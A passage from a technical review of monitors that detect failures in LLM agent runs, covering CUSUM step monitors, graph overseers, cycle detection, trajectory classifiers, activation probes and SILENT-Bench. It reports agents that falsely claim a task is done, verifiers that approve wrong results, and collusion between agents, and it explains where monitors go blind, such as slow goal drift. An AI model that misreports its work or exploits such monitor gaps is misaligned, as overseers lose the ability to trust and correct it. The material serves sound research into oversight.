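The same study lists "missing details in final output" among the silent failures of agent systems, meaning that an agent answers without an error but leaves out something crucial that the user asked for. The study labeled a run normal if it followed the expected path and repeated nothing, even if the answer was incomplete, so the 96% does not cover this failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a reason why omissions may be hard to detect, which is that they look like ordinary text and tool use.

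*MAADBench* tests detection on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. It compares 25 methods, some of which use token counts and embeddings as LumiMAS does, on 17,180 individual agent actions, about a fifth of them faulty. The methods depended heavily on labelled failures, and labels helped about 1.5 times as much as they do on ordinary tabular data. This is discouraging for detectors that learn only from normal runs. Errors that caused the task to fail were among the hardest to detect.

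## What do monitors of a run's order and structure add?

A total duration or an average token count doesn't show the order of a run's steps. Monitors that track this order can raise an alarm while a run is still going, and they can detect a step in the wrong place even when every step looks ordinary by itself. Some predict each step from the steps before it, others treat the agents and tools as a graph, and others learn from large collections of good and faulty runs. They help most with failures that unfold over several steps, such as loops and chains of tool errors. Few of their tests separately examine runs that stopped too early or skipped a check.

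### Predicting the next step

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that is trained only on healthy runs and scores a step in about 200 microseconds. It turns each step into 43 numbers, in three groups called channels. Thirty-two numbers encode the step's text by hashing its three-character fragments, which requires no embedding model. Four measure how improbable the agent's tokens were under the model that generated them. The other seven describe the action, including its type, duration, output length and any error.

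An echo-state network then predicts the next step's numbers. This is a recurrent neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed. Each step updates the network's state, where the influence of earlier steps gradually fades. Training fits only the last layer, which computes the prediction from that state, so it is an ordinary least-squares problem. Training took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network, which also learns its internal connections.

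The monitor compares the prediction with what the agent actually did. For each channel it takes the largest squared error, measured against the usual size of such errors on healthy runs, and averages it over several networks. The result is the step's surprise. One surprising step may mean nothing, so the monitor adds up surprise over time with CUSUM (cumulative sum), an old method from industrial quality control:

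S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k), with S_0 = 0

Here z_t is the surprise at step t in standard units, and k is an allowance that the monitor subtracts at every step so that ordinary fluctuations do not accumulate. The sum never falls below zero. In the invented example below, k is 0.5, the alarm threshold is 3.5, and the agent starts to go wrong at step 2.

| Step | Surprise z | z − 0.5 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
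| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.0 (alarm) |

No single step reaches 2 standard units, so a rule applied to each step separately would need a very low threshold to catch this run. If one step had a surprise of 3 and the following steps had 0, the sum would jump to 2.5, then shrink by 0.5 at each step and never trigger the alarm.

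The monitor keeps a separate sum for each channel and compares the largest with the threshold. Averaging over all 43 numbers would dilute a change that affects only four of them. The separate sums mattered more than the choice of network, since a GRU with the same sums did better than the echo-state network. Dubey set the threshold from healthy validation runs, usually so that about 5% of them would exceed it.

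The allowance also means that if an agent drifts from its goal slowly enough to keep the surprise below k, the sum stays near zero however long the run lasts. Dubey reports that every monitor of this kind in the study missed slow goal drift.

### Detection rates for injected failures

The agents ran on small open models (Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, with 3 to 8 billion parameters) and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey injected a failure at a known step and measured how often the monitor caught it across nine collections of runs. Not every collection contains every type of failure.

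| Injected failure | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 0.48–1.00 |
| Cascade of tool errors | 0.17–1.00, and at least 0.55 on seven of nine collections |
| Goal drift (abrupt) | 0.66–0.86 on four of five collections |
| Malformed tool result | 0.05–0.50 |
| Wrong document | 0.00–0.20 |

An agent that loops or struggles with a broken tool behaves differently from a healthy one. A wrong document is harder to detect from behavior because the agent reads it and reports on it in the usual way. LumiMAS's performance detector had the same difficulty with false database entries.

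This is a preprint by a single author. Most of the runs are loops in which one agent researches a question with tools, and the next step is probably harder to predict in a team whose orchestrator freely chooses the next speaker. Dubey describes all 2,823 runs as live runs against real tools in one passage but only 770 in another, so it is also unclear how realistic they are. The monitor did much worse on failures that were not injected.

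### Why the monitor needs time after the error

Dubey tested what memory contributes by comparing the network with the Mahalanobis distance, which has no memory of earlier steps. It measures how far a step lies from the average healthy step, allowing for correlations between features. Over 1,002 runs with an injected failure, the network's detection rate was 0.09 higher when the run ended within three steps of the failure's onset, 0.14 higher with four to eight steps left, and 0.40 higher with nine or more. Both methods missed 300 of these failures.

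The recursion explains this pattern. In the example above, the sum needed four raised steps to cross the threshold, and a run that ended after step 4 would have triggered no alarm. On two collections of short runs, a memoryless detector that uses the change between consecutive steps outperformed the network, with AUROCs of 0.848 against 0.777 and 0.665 against 0.556. The monitor also had little time to detect the Gemini agents' failures, which were followed by a median of four further steps, compared with eight for Qwen's. It detected 38% of Gemini's failures and 57% of Qwen's, but the rates were almost equal when the number of remaining steps was the same.

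Dubey tested the monitor on 1,882 multi-agent runs, 771 of which failed. The runs came from AFTraj-2K, a dataset released with *AgentForesight* (2026), a study of early failure prediction in multi-agent systems. The monitor ranked failed runs above successful ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745, but at the 5% false-alarm budget it detected only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as random alarms would catch. Of the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the error. Only 53 continued for at least nine steps after the error, and the monitor detected about half of those.

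This makes task verification failures harder to detect, because a verifier's mistaken approval is often the last step of a run, and no later steps follow from which a monitor could accumulate evidence.

### Features for the content of tool results

To catch corrupted content, Dubey added nine features that compare tool results with the request and with each other. They measure, for example, how far a result is from the query, whether structured data breaks off or contains odd characters, and whether a document shares relevant words with the question. Detection of corrupted content rose from 0.27 to 0.58 over 313 runs. Detection of behavioural failures such as looping also rose, from 0.74 to 0.79. (The abstract gives 0.28 and 0.59 for the content failures.)

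Part of the gain probably comes from an alarm that triggers more easily. The best version gives the new features their own threshold, so they can add detections without removing any. When all features shared one false-alarm budget, content detection reached only 0.45. The features also closely match the injected faults. The word-overlap feature separated off-topic documents perfectly, but the study had planted those documents itself.

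A wrong number in the right format still passes because nothing in the telemetry contradicts it, so detecting it requires an outside reference. On ATBench, a safety benchmark that Dubey did not build, the original monitor flagged 51% of runs in which an agent used excessive privileges but only 4% of runs with inaccurate information.

### Agents and tools as a graph

Some multi-agent failures lie in the connections between agents. The survey *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes message storms, in which agents exhaust their resources by messaging each other, and runaway delegation, in which an agent keeps passing its task to new subagents until it hits a limit. Both leave an obvious pattern in a graph of the agents' interactions. The survey also classes premature termination as a failure between agents, but it leaves a much less obvious pattern.

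He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, represent each agent and tool as a node, and each message or tool call as a directed edge with a time stamp. Before the run, they derive a static graph of permitted connections from the system's design. During the run, an overseer based on a language model builds a second graph of what actually happens and looks for three kinds of anomaly:

- A node anomaly is a fault in one agent or tool, such as an agent that uses a tool outside its permissions.
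- An edge anomaly is a fault in an exchange, such as a message that changes the task's parameters without authorisation.
- A path anomaly extends over several exchanges. A malicious instruction may pass through three agents before one acts on it, though each agent seems to do its own job properly.

The overseer can raise an alert, rewrite a message or negotiate with the agent at fault. He and colleagues tried the overseer on an e-mail assistant and Magentic-One, and report that it found unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion between agents. Two case studies can show that the method finds such problems, but not how many it misses or how often it interrupts a good run. Pathak and colleagues also call the evaluation limited.

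The static graph is also limited for verification because it lists what agents may do, not what they must do. If a team skips its last review, every remaining edge is still permitted. The overseer could notice the gap by reading the messages, but detection would then depend more on the language model's judgement than on the graph. He and colleagues do include incomplete results among the failures they want to detect. They consider failures of the overall output the hardest to diagnose, especially in open-ended tasks without a known correct answer.

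### Useful and useless repetition

A loop is easy to see in a graph, but agents also repeat steps for good reasons. A stock-market assistant comparing two companies calls the same price tool twice and gets new information each time. If it requests the same price twice, the second call is wasted. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, try to detect only wasteful loops.

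Their method lists a run's operations in chronological order and counts how often each sequence of consecutive operations recurs. It marks a run as suspicious if a sequence's count exceeds the average by more than half a standard deviation. It then compares the embeddings of the steps' outputs and raises an alarm only if two steps under the same parent operation produced nearly the same content. They tested this on 1,575 runs, of which 57 contained a bad cycle.

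| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of connections in the graph | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Repeated sequences | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The combined method found 49 of the 57 bad cycles, with about 30 false alarms. Checking only for repeated sequences found 50, but with over 100 false alarms. Checking only for similar outputs caused 267 false alarms, mostly because the price histories of two different companies can have almost identical embeddings. Such histories have the same format and words and differ only in their numbers.

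These results are probably optimistic, since George and colleagues report each method at its best threshold and don't describe a separate test set. Some of the bad cycles also ended when the run hit the framework's recursion limit, which already produces an explicit error.

The study nevertheless affects how to interpret the high accuracy that Pathak and colleagues reported. Their team, which shares several members with this one, used a similar stock-market assistant but counted any repeated call as a cycle. It found cycles in 1,484 of roughly 4,700 runs, compared with 57 of 1,575 here. The two studies used different sets of models, which may explain some of the gap, but the stricter rule probably labelled a good deal of useful repetition as failure.

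Developers can also look for dangerous loops before a run starts. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that searches an agent program's code for paths that can return to model calls or other costly operations without an effective limit. For instance, capping an inner agent's turns does not stop an outer loop in which an evaluator keeps sending the work back. Code analysis can find a missing limit, but it does not show whether another pass through a permitted loop achieved anything.

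### Agents that act on outdated information

Order also matters when agents share a memory. Suppose one agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds writing a flight request. Meanwhile, the traveller uses another agent to move the trip to 21 June. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June. Nothing crashes, and the booking agent's own messages are consistent.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* calls this stale generation and defines it by the order of three events. Agent A reads a value at time r_A, agent B writes to the same place at time w_B, and A commits its own work at time w_A. The anomaly occurs if

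r_A < w_B < w_A

and the value that A read differs from the one that B wrote. In the example, A reads 14 June at time 0, B writes 21 June at time 1, and A books at time 2, so both conditions hold. The paper defines three related anomalies. A tool may disappear between the moment an agent chooses it and the moment the agent calls it. An agent may build on work that another agent has since withdrawn. Or the system may carry out two actions in a different order from the one the agent intended, which is serious if one of them is a payment.

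The detectors for these anomalies are fixed rules that need no training data. The paper includes machine-checked proofs that each rule flags exactly the event histories that match its formal specification. For withdrawn work, though, an ordinary trace does not record enough about which agent relied on what. The rule for such traces is therefore broader and also flags harmless reads of values that were there from the start.

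The proofs do not establish that a flagged run went wrong. In follow-up tests, the share of flagged mismatches that would have changed an agent's decision ranged from 0% for an agent that works independently of the shared value to 100% for one that assesses it. The frequency of stale generation also varied by task, with rates of 1%, 35% and 100% on three workloads in 300 GPT-4o sessions. The author designed the workloads with the lowest and highest rates to produce such extremes, so the rates do not show how common the problem is in practice. The paper also reproduces a related fault in released software, ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, in which one update silently overwrites another.

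MAST has no category for these failures, and the benchmarks behind such taxonomies rarely make agents compete for shared data. Detecting these failures requires a log of when each agent read and wrote each value, which many traces do not include.

### Detectors that learn from whole trajectories

Instead of writing rules, researchers can train a model on recorded trajectories (sequences of steps). Pathak and colleagues and *Trajectory Guard* train small models. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter language model. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to warn of failure before the run ends, and *AgentForesight* uses a 7-billion-parameter language model to audit a multi-agent run as it unfolds. These methods differ in the labels they need and in what counts as a failure.

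| Detector | Training data | Failures in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues | Normal runs for SVDD, normal and anomalous runs for XGBoost | Wrong path, any repeated call, recorded errors |
| *Trajectory Guard* | Good runs, with synthetic failures to set the threshold | Inserted steps, security attacks, 184 failed multi-agent runs |
| TrajAD (Liu and colleagues) | Good runs and synthetic failures, with the faulty step marked | Reasoning and execution errors, redundant steps, failure to stop |
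| PrefixGuard (Huang and colleagues) | A final pass or fail verdict for each run | All failed runs on four benchmarks, not sorted by type |
| *AgentForesight* | Multi-agent runs in which the decisive error is known | Errors in three domains, including mathematics and coding, and an outside set of multi-agent failures |

Pathak and colleagues found little benefit from failure labels, since SVDD did almost as well as XGBoost. This result probably depends on their labelling rule, which uses only the shape of the trace. Labels based on whether the answer was right would be much harder to predict from normal runs alone.

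*Trajectory Guard* used GPT-5 to insert one to three steps that did not belong into good plans, such as closing a music app in the middle of a music search. The detector reached F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.94 on two such datasets. On the validation data, training it only to reconstruct the sequence of steps gave 0.75, training it only to match plans to tasks gave 0.82, and doing both gave 0.92. So the order of steps helped, but less than the task description. The synthetic tests add steps and never just remove one, so they do not measure whether the detector would notice a plan that lacks its final check.

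The same study reports a recall of 0.92 on 184 failed runs from real multi-agent systems. That figure is hard to interpret because the set contains no successful runs, so the false positive rate can't be measured. Two of the language models in the comparison had a recall of 1.00. The detector may also flag these logs simply because they come from different systems than its training data.

Liu and colleagues built a dataset of more than 60,000 runs, half good and half faulty, and trained TrajAD on about 90% of it. They made each faulty run by changing a step in a good one and having a language model continue from there. TrajAD reached an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training, and it held up well on a domain left out of its training. But only the faulty runs contain text from the model that continued them, so TrajAD may have learned to recognise some of that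 model's style as well as the errors.

TrajAD also has no category for an agent that stops too soon, although it has categories for an agent that continues after the task is done and one that invents a plan for an impossible task. An incomplete run might count as a task failure, but TrajAD creates those failures by changing a thought or an action, not by ending the run early.

*AgentForesight* reports better results than larger general models. On AFTraj-2K it scored 66.4 on a measure that requires the exact error step, almost 20 points above DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On failures from multi-agent systems that were not in its training data, it identified the right agent in 73% of cases and the right step in 58%. But it runs a language model at every step, which takes far longer than Dubey's 200 microseconds.

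### Outcome labels and the value of order

Huang and colleagues' PrefixGuard comes closest to covering the failures that matter most to users, because its labels show whether each run passed the benchmark's own test. The failed runs may therefore include incomplete and badly checked work, but the study does not count these cases separately.

PrefixGuard first converts each step into a record of the action, the tool, its arguments and the result. It turns the words of this record into a vector and sorts the vector into one of 16 or 32 event types learned during training. A GRU then processes the events in order and updates the estimated risk that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. The training targets come from the run's final verdict and the number of steps remaining, so no one has to mark the step where a run went wrong.

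In one example, two runs try to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. Both diagnose the problem and refill the data allowance. The successful run then checks the network settings and switches the phone from 2G to a faster network. The failed run calls a tool that does not exist and repeats its repairs without changing the network. PrefixGuard raises its first alert at step 13 of the failed run, which ends at step 20.

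With the false-alarm rate capped at 10%, PrefixGuard detected between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. LogBERT and a similar log monitor, which learn only what normal sequences look like, detected 8% to 56% on three of the benchmarks. Two other baselines caught most failures on those three, but their alerts usually came just before the run ended, leaving little time to intervene.

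Huang and colleagues have not measured how well the monitor performs on new tasks or agents. They split the runs at random, so the same tasks and agents can appear in both training and test data. Because the step records contain words from the task, the monitor may partly have learned which tasks are difficult. The verdicts are also imperfect. When the researchers checked 265 "successful" runs of a retail agent against five rules for using its tools, 21 had broken at least one, for example by changing an order whose status no longer allowed it.

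Huang and colleagues also tested how much the order of steps contributed by comparing PrefixGuard with a network that received the same step records pooled without their sequence. PrefixGuard ranked risky runs better than the pooled network by 2.4 points on one benchmark and 0.5 on another, but worse by 2.4 and 1.8 points on the other two. Sorting steps into event types loses some accuracy, and a GRU that skips this stage would range from 2.8 points ahead of the pooled network to 0.5 behind. PrefixGuard's advantage over the strongest older method was much larger, at 12 to 22 points, and came mainly from the detail in the step records and the pass or fail labels. In daily use, someone would have to supply those labels by checking the results of past runs.

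## Why do incomplete and invalid results look normal?

An anomaly detector compares a run with earlier runs. It does not check the result against the task and the state of the world, which determine whether the result is complete and correct. Anomaly detection therefore works only if failed runs also behave unusually, an assumption that Solomon and colleagues state for LumiMAS. This assumption holds well for loops and tool errors, but often fails when an agent leaves work undone or a verifier approves a wrong result.

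### Two runs that differ only in the answer

In a hypothetical example, a team of agents has to add up three invoices of 240, 310 and 175. One agent reads them, another adds the amounts, and a verifier approves the total. The team does this twice and makes a mistake the second time.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 6 | 6 |
| Tool calls | 3 | 3 |
| Tokens | 1,850 | 1,850 |
| Duration | 14 seconds | 14 seconds |
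| Reported total | 725 | 715 |
| Verifier's decision | Approved | Approved |

The correct total is 725. A detector that uses only the calls, tokens and duration receives the same input for both runs, so it gives them the same score and flags both or neither, whatever its threshold. A larger network, more training runs or labelled failures would not help, because these features are identical for the two runs.

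The order of events does not reveal the error either, because both runs call the same agents and tools in the same sequence. The text differs by only one digit, so a very sensitive text detector might score the two reports slightly differently, but it would have no basis for rating 715 as the more unusual number. Finding the error requires adding up the invoices again.

### A limit on every detector

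Real runs are rarely identical, so what matters is how much the features of failed and successful runs overlap. The total variation distance (TV) measures this. Let p_F(x) be the share of failed runs with feature values x, and p_S(x) the share of successful runs with those values. Then

TV = ½ Σₓ |p_F(x) − p_S(x)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the feature distributions of failed and successful runs is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no values in common. If a detector uses only these features, its recall can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV.

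The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of feature values that trigger an alarm. Recall is the sum of p_F(x) over A, and the false positive rate is the sum of p_S(x) over A, so

recall − false positive rate = Σ_{x∈A} [p_F(x) − p_S(x)]

This sum is largest when A contains exactly the values that are more common among failed runs. Since p_F and p_S each add up to 1, the positive differences between them have the same total as the negative ones, apart from the sign. Each total is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is TV. Therefore

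recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

In the following invented example, the only feature is whether a run was short, medium or long.

| Duration | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 10% |
| Medium | 50% | 80% |
| Long | 30% | 10% |

Here TV is ½ × (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. A detector that flags at most 10% of the good runs can catch at most 40% of the failures, however it uses the durations. Flagging all short and long runs reaches the limit set by TV, because the recall of 50% is 30 percentage points above the false positive rate of 20%. The overlap also limits AUROC to at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, or about 0.76 here.

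An anomaly detector can fall well short of this limit because it learns only what normal runs look like and flags whatever is rare among them. Suppose that 95% of failed runs but only 80% of successful runs have a medium duration. A detector that flags unusual durations catches 5% of the failed runs and wrongly flags 20% of the successful ones, so its AUROC is below 0.5.

The limit applies to a particular set of features. Adding a feature can raise it, so it matters what evidence each kind of verification failure leaves.

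### Skipped checks, wrong approvals and early stops

Skipping a check reduces a run's calls, tokens and time, but the reduction is noticeable only if it is large compared with their normal variation. If runs last 60 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 10, skipping a five-second review changes the duration by only half a standard deviation. The number of calls to the verifier is a better signal if it is normally one and drops to zero. But an incomplete check usually still involves a call. ChatDev's reviewers reviewed the chess program without checking it against the rules of chess, so a monitor that counts reviews would have found the expected number.

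A wrong approval can look the same as a correct one, as the invoice example shows. A confused verifier may write more than usual, but this side effect does not always occur. The work that reaches the verifier may also look consistent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of long agent runs, found that the first error tends to come early and that accuracy per step never recovers. The later steps build on the error, and none looks anomalous by itself. Some of the failures were easier to see, since 21% of the runs contained at least one turn the system could not read as a valid action.

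A monitor that recognised every careless check might still not identify which runs failed. In the ChatDev runs that Cemri and colleagues examined, such checks were about as common in successes as in failures, so TV was zero for incomplete verification and 0.05 for incorrect verification.

Early stopping is visible only when normal runs are all about the same length. A run that ends after 6 steps stands out if the team always needs 11 to 13, but not if it needs anywhere from 4 to 20. The short, wrong runs that Pathak and colleagues' detectors missed overlapped in length with normal runs.

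The relationship between run length and false success can even reverse within one benchmark. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task although the records show that it has not. On the easiest AppWorld tasks, agents that falsely reported success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, agents that falsely reported success averaged 51 calls, compared with 34 for those that admitted failure. A monitor that looks for short runs would find the false reports on easy tasks but miss them on hard ones.

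### Unnoticed failures in the reference runs

The reference set can also hide failures. Suppose again that normal runs last 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and that the alarm threshold is 3 standard deviations. A run that stops after 25 seconds is 3.5 standard deviations below the average, so it triggers an alarm.

Now suppose that 30% of the reference runs were early stops that nobody noticed, with an average length of 30 seconds and the same spread. The mean of the whole set falls to 51 seconds, and its standard deviation rises to 17:

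μ = 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51

σ = √(10² + 0.7 × 0.3 × 30²) = √289 = 17

The run that stops after 25 seconds now scores 1.5. An alarm would require a run shorter than 51 − 3 × 17 = 0 seconds, so no early stop can trigger one. The detector also now flags slow runs only if they last more than 102 seconds, up from 90.

An autoencoder has the same problem, since it also learns to reconstruct any training runs that stopped early. Training it only on successful runs would exclude those runs, but not runs in which a careless review happened to do no harm.

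### SILENT-Bench

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, by Naagarajan and Streif, allows a direct test of this argument. It introduces SILENT-Bench, a collection of runs in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or an online shop. The main test set has 660 runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model. A run succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the required state, regardless of what the agent told the customer.

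Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, and the detectors learned what is normal from these trusted runs. To keep the test fair, Naagarajan and Streif removed each successful run from the reference set before scoring it. This design avoids the problem of unnoticed failures.

The researchers replayed each of the 596 failed runs and tested after every step whether the correct actions could still bring the database into the required state. In 530 runs they always could, so these failures were omissions, in which the agent left work undone but did no damage. The other 66 runs contained an action that made that state unreachable. In one omission, the agent looked up a customer's details and transferred the customer to a human colleague without changing the reservation, in a conversation that was polite and contained no error.

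SILENT-Bench's runs use a single agent, with no second agent to review its work. The benchmark can therefore measure how well monitors detect unfinished tasks, but not how well they detect a verifier's wrong approval.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Cycle detection | 0.670 | Not reported | Not reported |
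| Graph rarity | 0.619 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| Internal activations | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |

A language-model judge in the same study did not rank failed runs above successful ones any better than chance.

The figures for all runs combined may be misleading because the agent succeeded much more often in airline runs (46 of 200) than in retail runs (18 of 460). A rule that ranked every retail run as more suspicious than every airline run would score about 0.73 without using any information about what happened in them. Only internal activations score higher in the table. The separate airline and retail results are more informative, though the retail figures are uncertain because so few retail runs succeeded.

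### Length, loops and text on unfinished work

On airline tasks, failing agents worked longer before they gave up, so a long transcript was a useful warning sign. On retail tasks, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, so flagging long transcripts would be slightly misleading, although the retail score is close enough to 0.5 (chance) that length may carry no information there. Either way, a developer could not carry the rule over from one domain to the other, and Naagarajan and Streif fit these baselines separately for each domain. Across eleven test sets with different tasks and models, transcript length scored from 0.46 to 0.82.

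For cycle detection, the researchers rebuilt the method of George and colleagues, which looks for repeated operations and then for repeated content. Counting repeated tool calls and transitions gave an AUROC of only 0.570. Such repetition appeared in 27% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, so flagging every run that contained it would give a recall only 13 percentage points above the false positive rate. An agent can hand over the task and stop without repeating anything.

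Comparing the content of steps worked better, at 0.660, because agents that are giving up tend to write similar things repeatedly. The two stages together reached 0.670. These scores are consistent with the good results George and colleagues reported, since their method was built to find wasteful loops and most SILENT-Bench failures are of other kinds.

Graph rarity follows the general idea behind SentinelAgent. It builds a graph of which tool calls follow each other in successful runs, then counts how many transitions in a new run are not in that graph and how often the run calls the same tool twice in a row. It scored 0.619. The original SentinelAgent also uses a language model to read the messages, so this result covers only the structural part. A run that stops early rarely contains a new transition, and the score does not count expected transitions that are absent from the run.

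The text detector measures how far the agent's messages are from the average of the trusted runs. It used the same embedding model as LumiMAS and scored 0.551. It had scored 0.805 on a smaller set of 165 runs in which GPT-4o played the customer. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, played the customer instead, the score fell to 0.547, although the agent and its settings stayed the same. The detector uses only the agent's messages, so changing the customer must have affected how the agent wrote.

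That comparison includes few successful runs (21 with GPT-4o and 13 with Qwen), and the mix of domains also affects the result. On airline runs alone, the text detector still reached 0.745 with the open model as the customer. Even so, a developer who tests a text monitor on simulated customers can't assume it will work equally well on real ones.

### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey also tested whether monitors that detect injected failures can find natural ones. Of 30 runs with no injected fault, 11 failed. Seven were silent aborts, which ended without a proper answer. Three contained an invented count, and one blended retrieved material into an unsupported answer. The agents ran at a high sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random and mistakes more likely.

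The monitors ranked these failures at or below chance, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42, and detected only one of the three invented counts. Part of the problem was calibration, because the monitors were trained on runs at a lower temperature. But even after recalibration at the higher temperature, they still flagged 36% of the healthy runs.

A likely reason for the AUROCs below 0.5 is that an early abort gives Dubey's main monitor fewer steps to accumulate surprise, so an aborted run can end with a lower maximum than a healthy run that continues. With only 11 failures, however, the AUROCs could also be low by chance. In this test, high detection rates for injected loops and tool errors did not carry over to the failures the agents produced by themselves. A simple rule that checks whether the last step contains an answer found all seven aborts.

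### What labelled failures reveal

Failed and successful runs overlap heavily, but not completely. Detectors trained on labelled failures can find differences that an anomaly detector misses, as Advani shows with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The study used 9,876 customer-service runs from tau2-bench, the successor to the benchmark behind SILENT-Bench. They included 616 false successes and 8,146 genuine ones. Advani represented each run by its words and word pairs, gave more weight to those that occur in few runs, and trained classifiers to separate the two groups. On tasks absent from the training data, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85. A neural language model with 184 million parameters did no better than a linear classifier.

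Advani identified the false successes partly by phrases in the agent's final message, so a classifier could have learned those phrases rather than anything about the failure. But removing the final message from the classifier's input hardly changed the result. With a random split of the runs, the AUROC was 0.924 without the final message and 0.934 with only that message. Other parts of the conversation must therefore also differ between genuine and false successes.

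These differences depend on the type of task. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, reached at most 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83. A classifier learns which differences matter from examples of failure, while an anomaly detector flags every unusual phrase. This helps explain why the text detector in SILENT-Bench found little signal even though text can carry a useful one. The comparison is loose because the studies used different agents and kinds of failure.

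Advani reports an even higher AUROC, 0.95, in AppWorld for classifiers that saw only the sequence of calls. Agents that falsely reported success often read the same records several times and then declared the task finished without changing anything. Agents that admitted failure more often tried repeatedly to place an order or make another change. All the runs in this test had failed, though, so the 0.95 measures how well the classifiers separate false reports from honest ones, not how well they would find failures among successful runs.

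The pattern is still useful, but only if the monitor has the user's request. If the user asked for a payment and the trace contains reads but no call that could make the payment, the payment is missing. The same reads would be a complete answer if the user had asked about past payments.

### Internal activations

The strongest single signal in SILENT-Bench came from inside the model. At each step, just before the agent acts, Naagarajan and Streif read the activations in the model's last layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, these are 4,096 numbers. They then measure how far the numbers lie from their averages over the trusted runs:

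z_t = ‖(h_t − μ)/σ‖₂ / √d

Here h_t is the list of activations at step t, μ and σ contain the average and standard deviation of each activation in the trusted runs, and d is the length of the list. If the list had only two activations, one and three standard deviations from their averages, the score would be √((1² + 3²)/2), or about 2.2. A run's score is its highest step score. The method needs no labelled failures or extra calls to the model.

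The AUROC of 0.787 is well above those for transcript length and text, and it is almost the same for airline and retail. But part of the signal comes from length. Removing the part of each score that length could predict lowered the AUROC to 0.679.

The score was lower still when a run left no visible error. Naagarajan and Streif pooled runs from other parts of the study and discarded those with a tool error, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. On these runs, activations scored 0.624 (95% confidence interval 0.523 to 0.720). The text detector scored 0.582, and its interval includes chance. The 0.624 is the more relevant figure for failures that give no warning, and they present it that way.

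The activation and text detectors catch partly different failures. In the smaller set of 165 runs, 144 failed. When each detector was allowed to flag 10% of the trusted runs, 62 of the failures were flagged by both detectors, 18 by the activation detector alone, and 28 by the text detector alone, while 36 were missed by both. Only the activation detector caught an agent trying to exchange an order with an invented order number. The text detector missed it because the request read like any other. Some agents transferred the customer to a human in their first step, and in those runs the wording was distinctive but the activations were not.

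Naagarajan and Streif used the same set of runs to test how unnoticed failures in the reference data affect the two signals. When failed runs made up 30% of the supposedly trusted ones, the AUROC of the text detector fell from 0.857 to 0.753, while that of the activations stayed at about 0.84. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the successful runs were also part of the reference. The activations are more stable because their reference is an average over steps, and most steps in an abandoned run are ordinary. The text reference uses one embedding for each run, so the language of giving up directly becomes part of the detector's baseline.

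### Activations and wrong answers

The evidence is less clear for wrong totals than for abandoned tasks. Naagarajan and Streif also tested agents that had a calculator on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports. In these tests, a silent failure is a confident wrong answer. Across seven combinations of task and model, activations scored between 0.63 and 0.81 and beat the text detector in six. However, transcript length, a much simpler signal, did as well as activations or better in three of the seven. Activations are therefore often useful on these tasks, but not reliably better than transcript length.

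Other studies train a probe, a small classifier that learns from activations in runs with known outcomes. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to stop runs early when they were likely to fail. In TextCraft, a crafting game played in text, the probes predicted eventual failure after the first round with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 for two small Qwen models. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUROC for one model was 0.59 after the first round but rose to 0.90 by the third. For another model, the early predictions were near chance.

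A failure prediction made after one round may reflect how hard the task is rather than how the run is going. If the agent nearly always fails a task, a probe can predict failure just by recognising the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by calculating AUROC within tasks, so recognising a hard task gives no advantage. This matters for monitoring because a warning that a task is hard does not show which of its runs went wrong.

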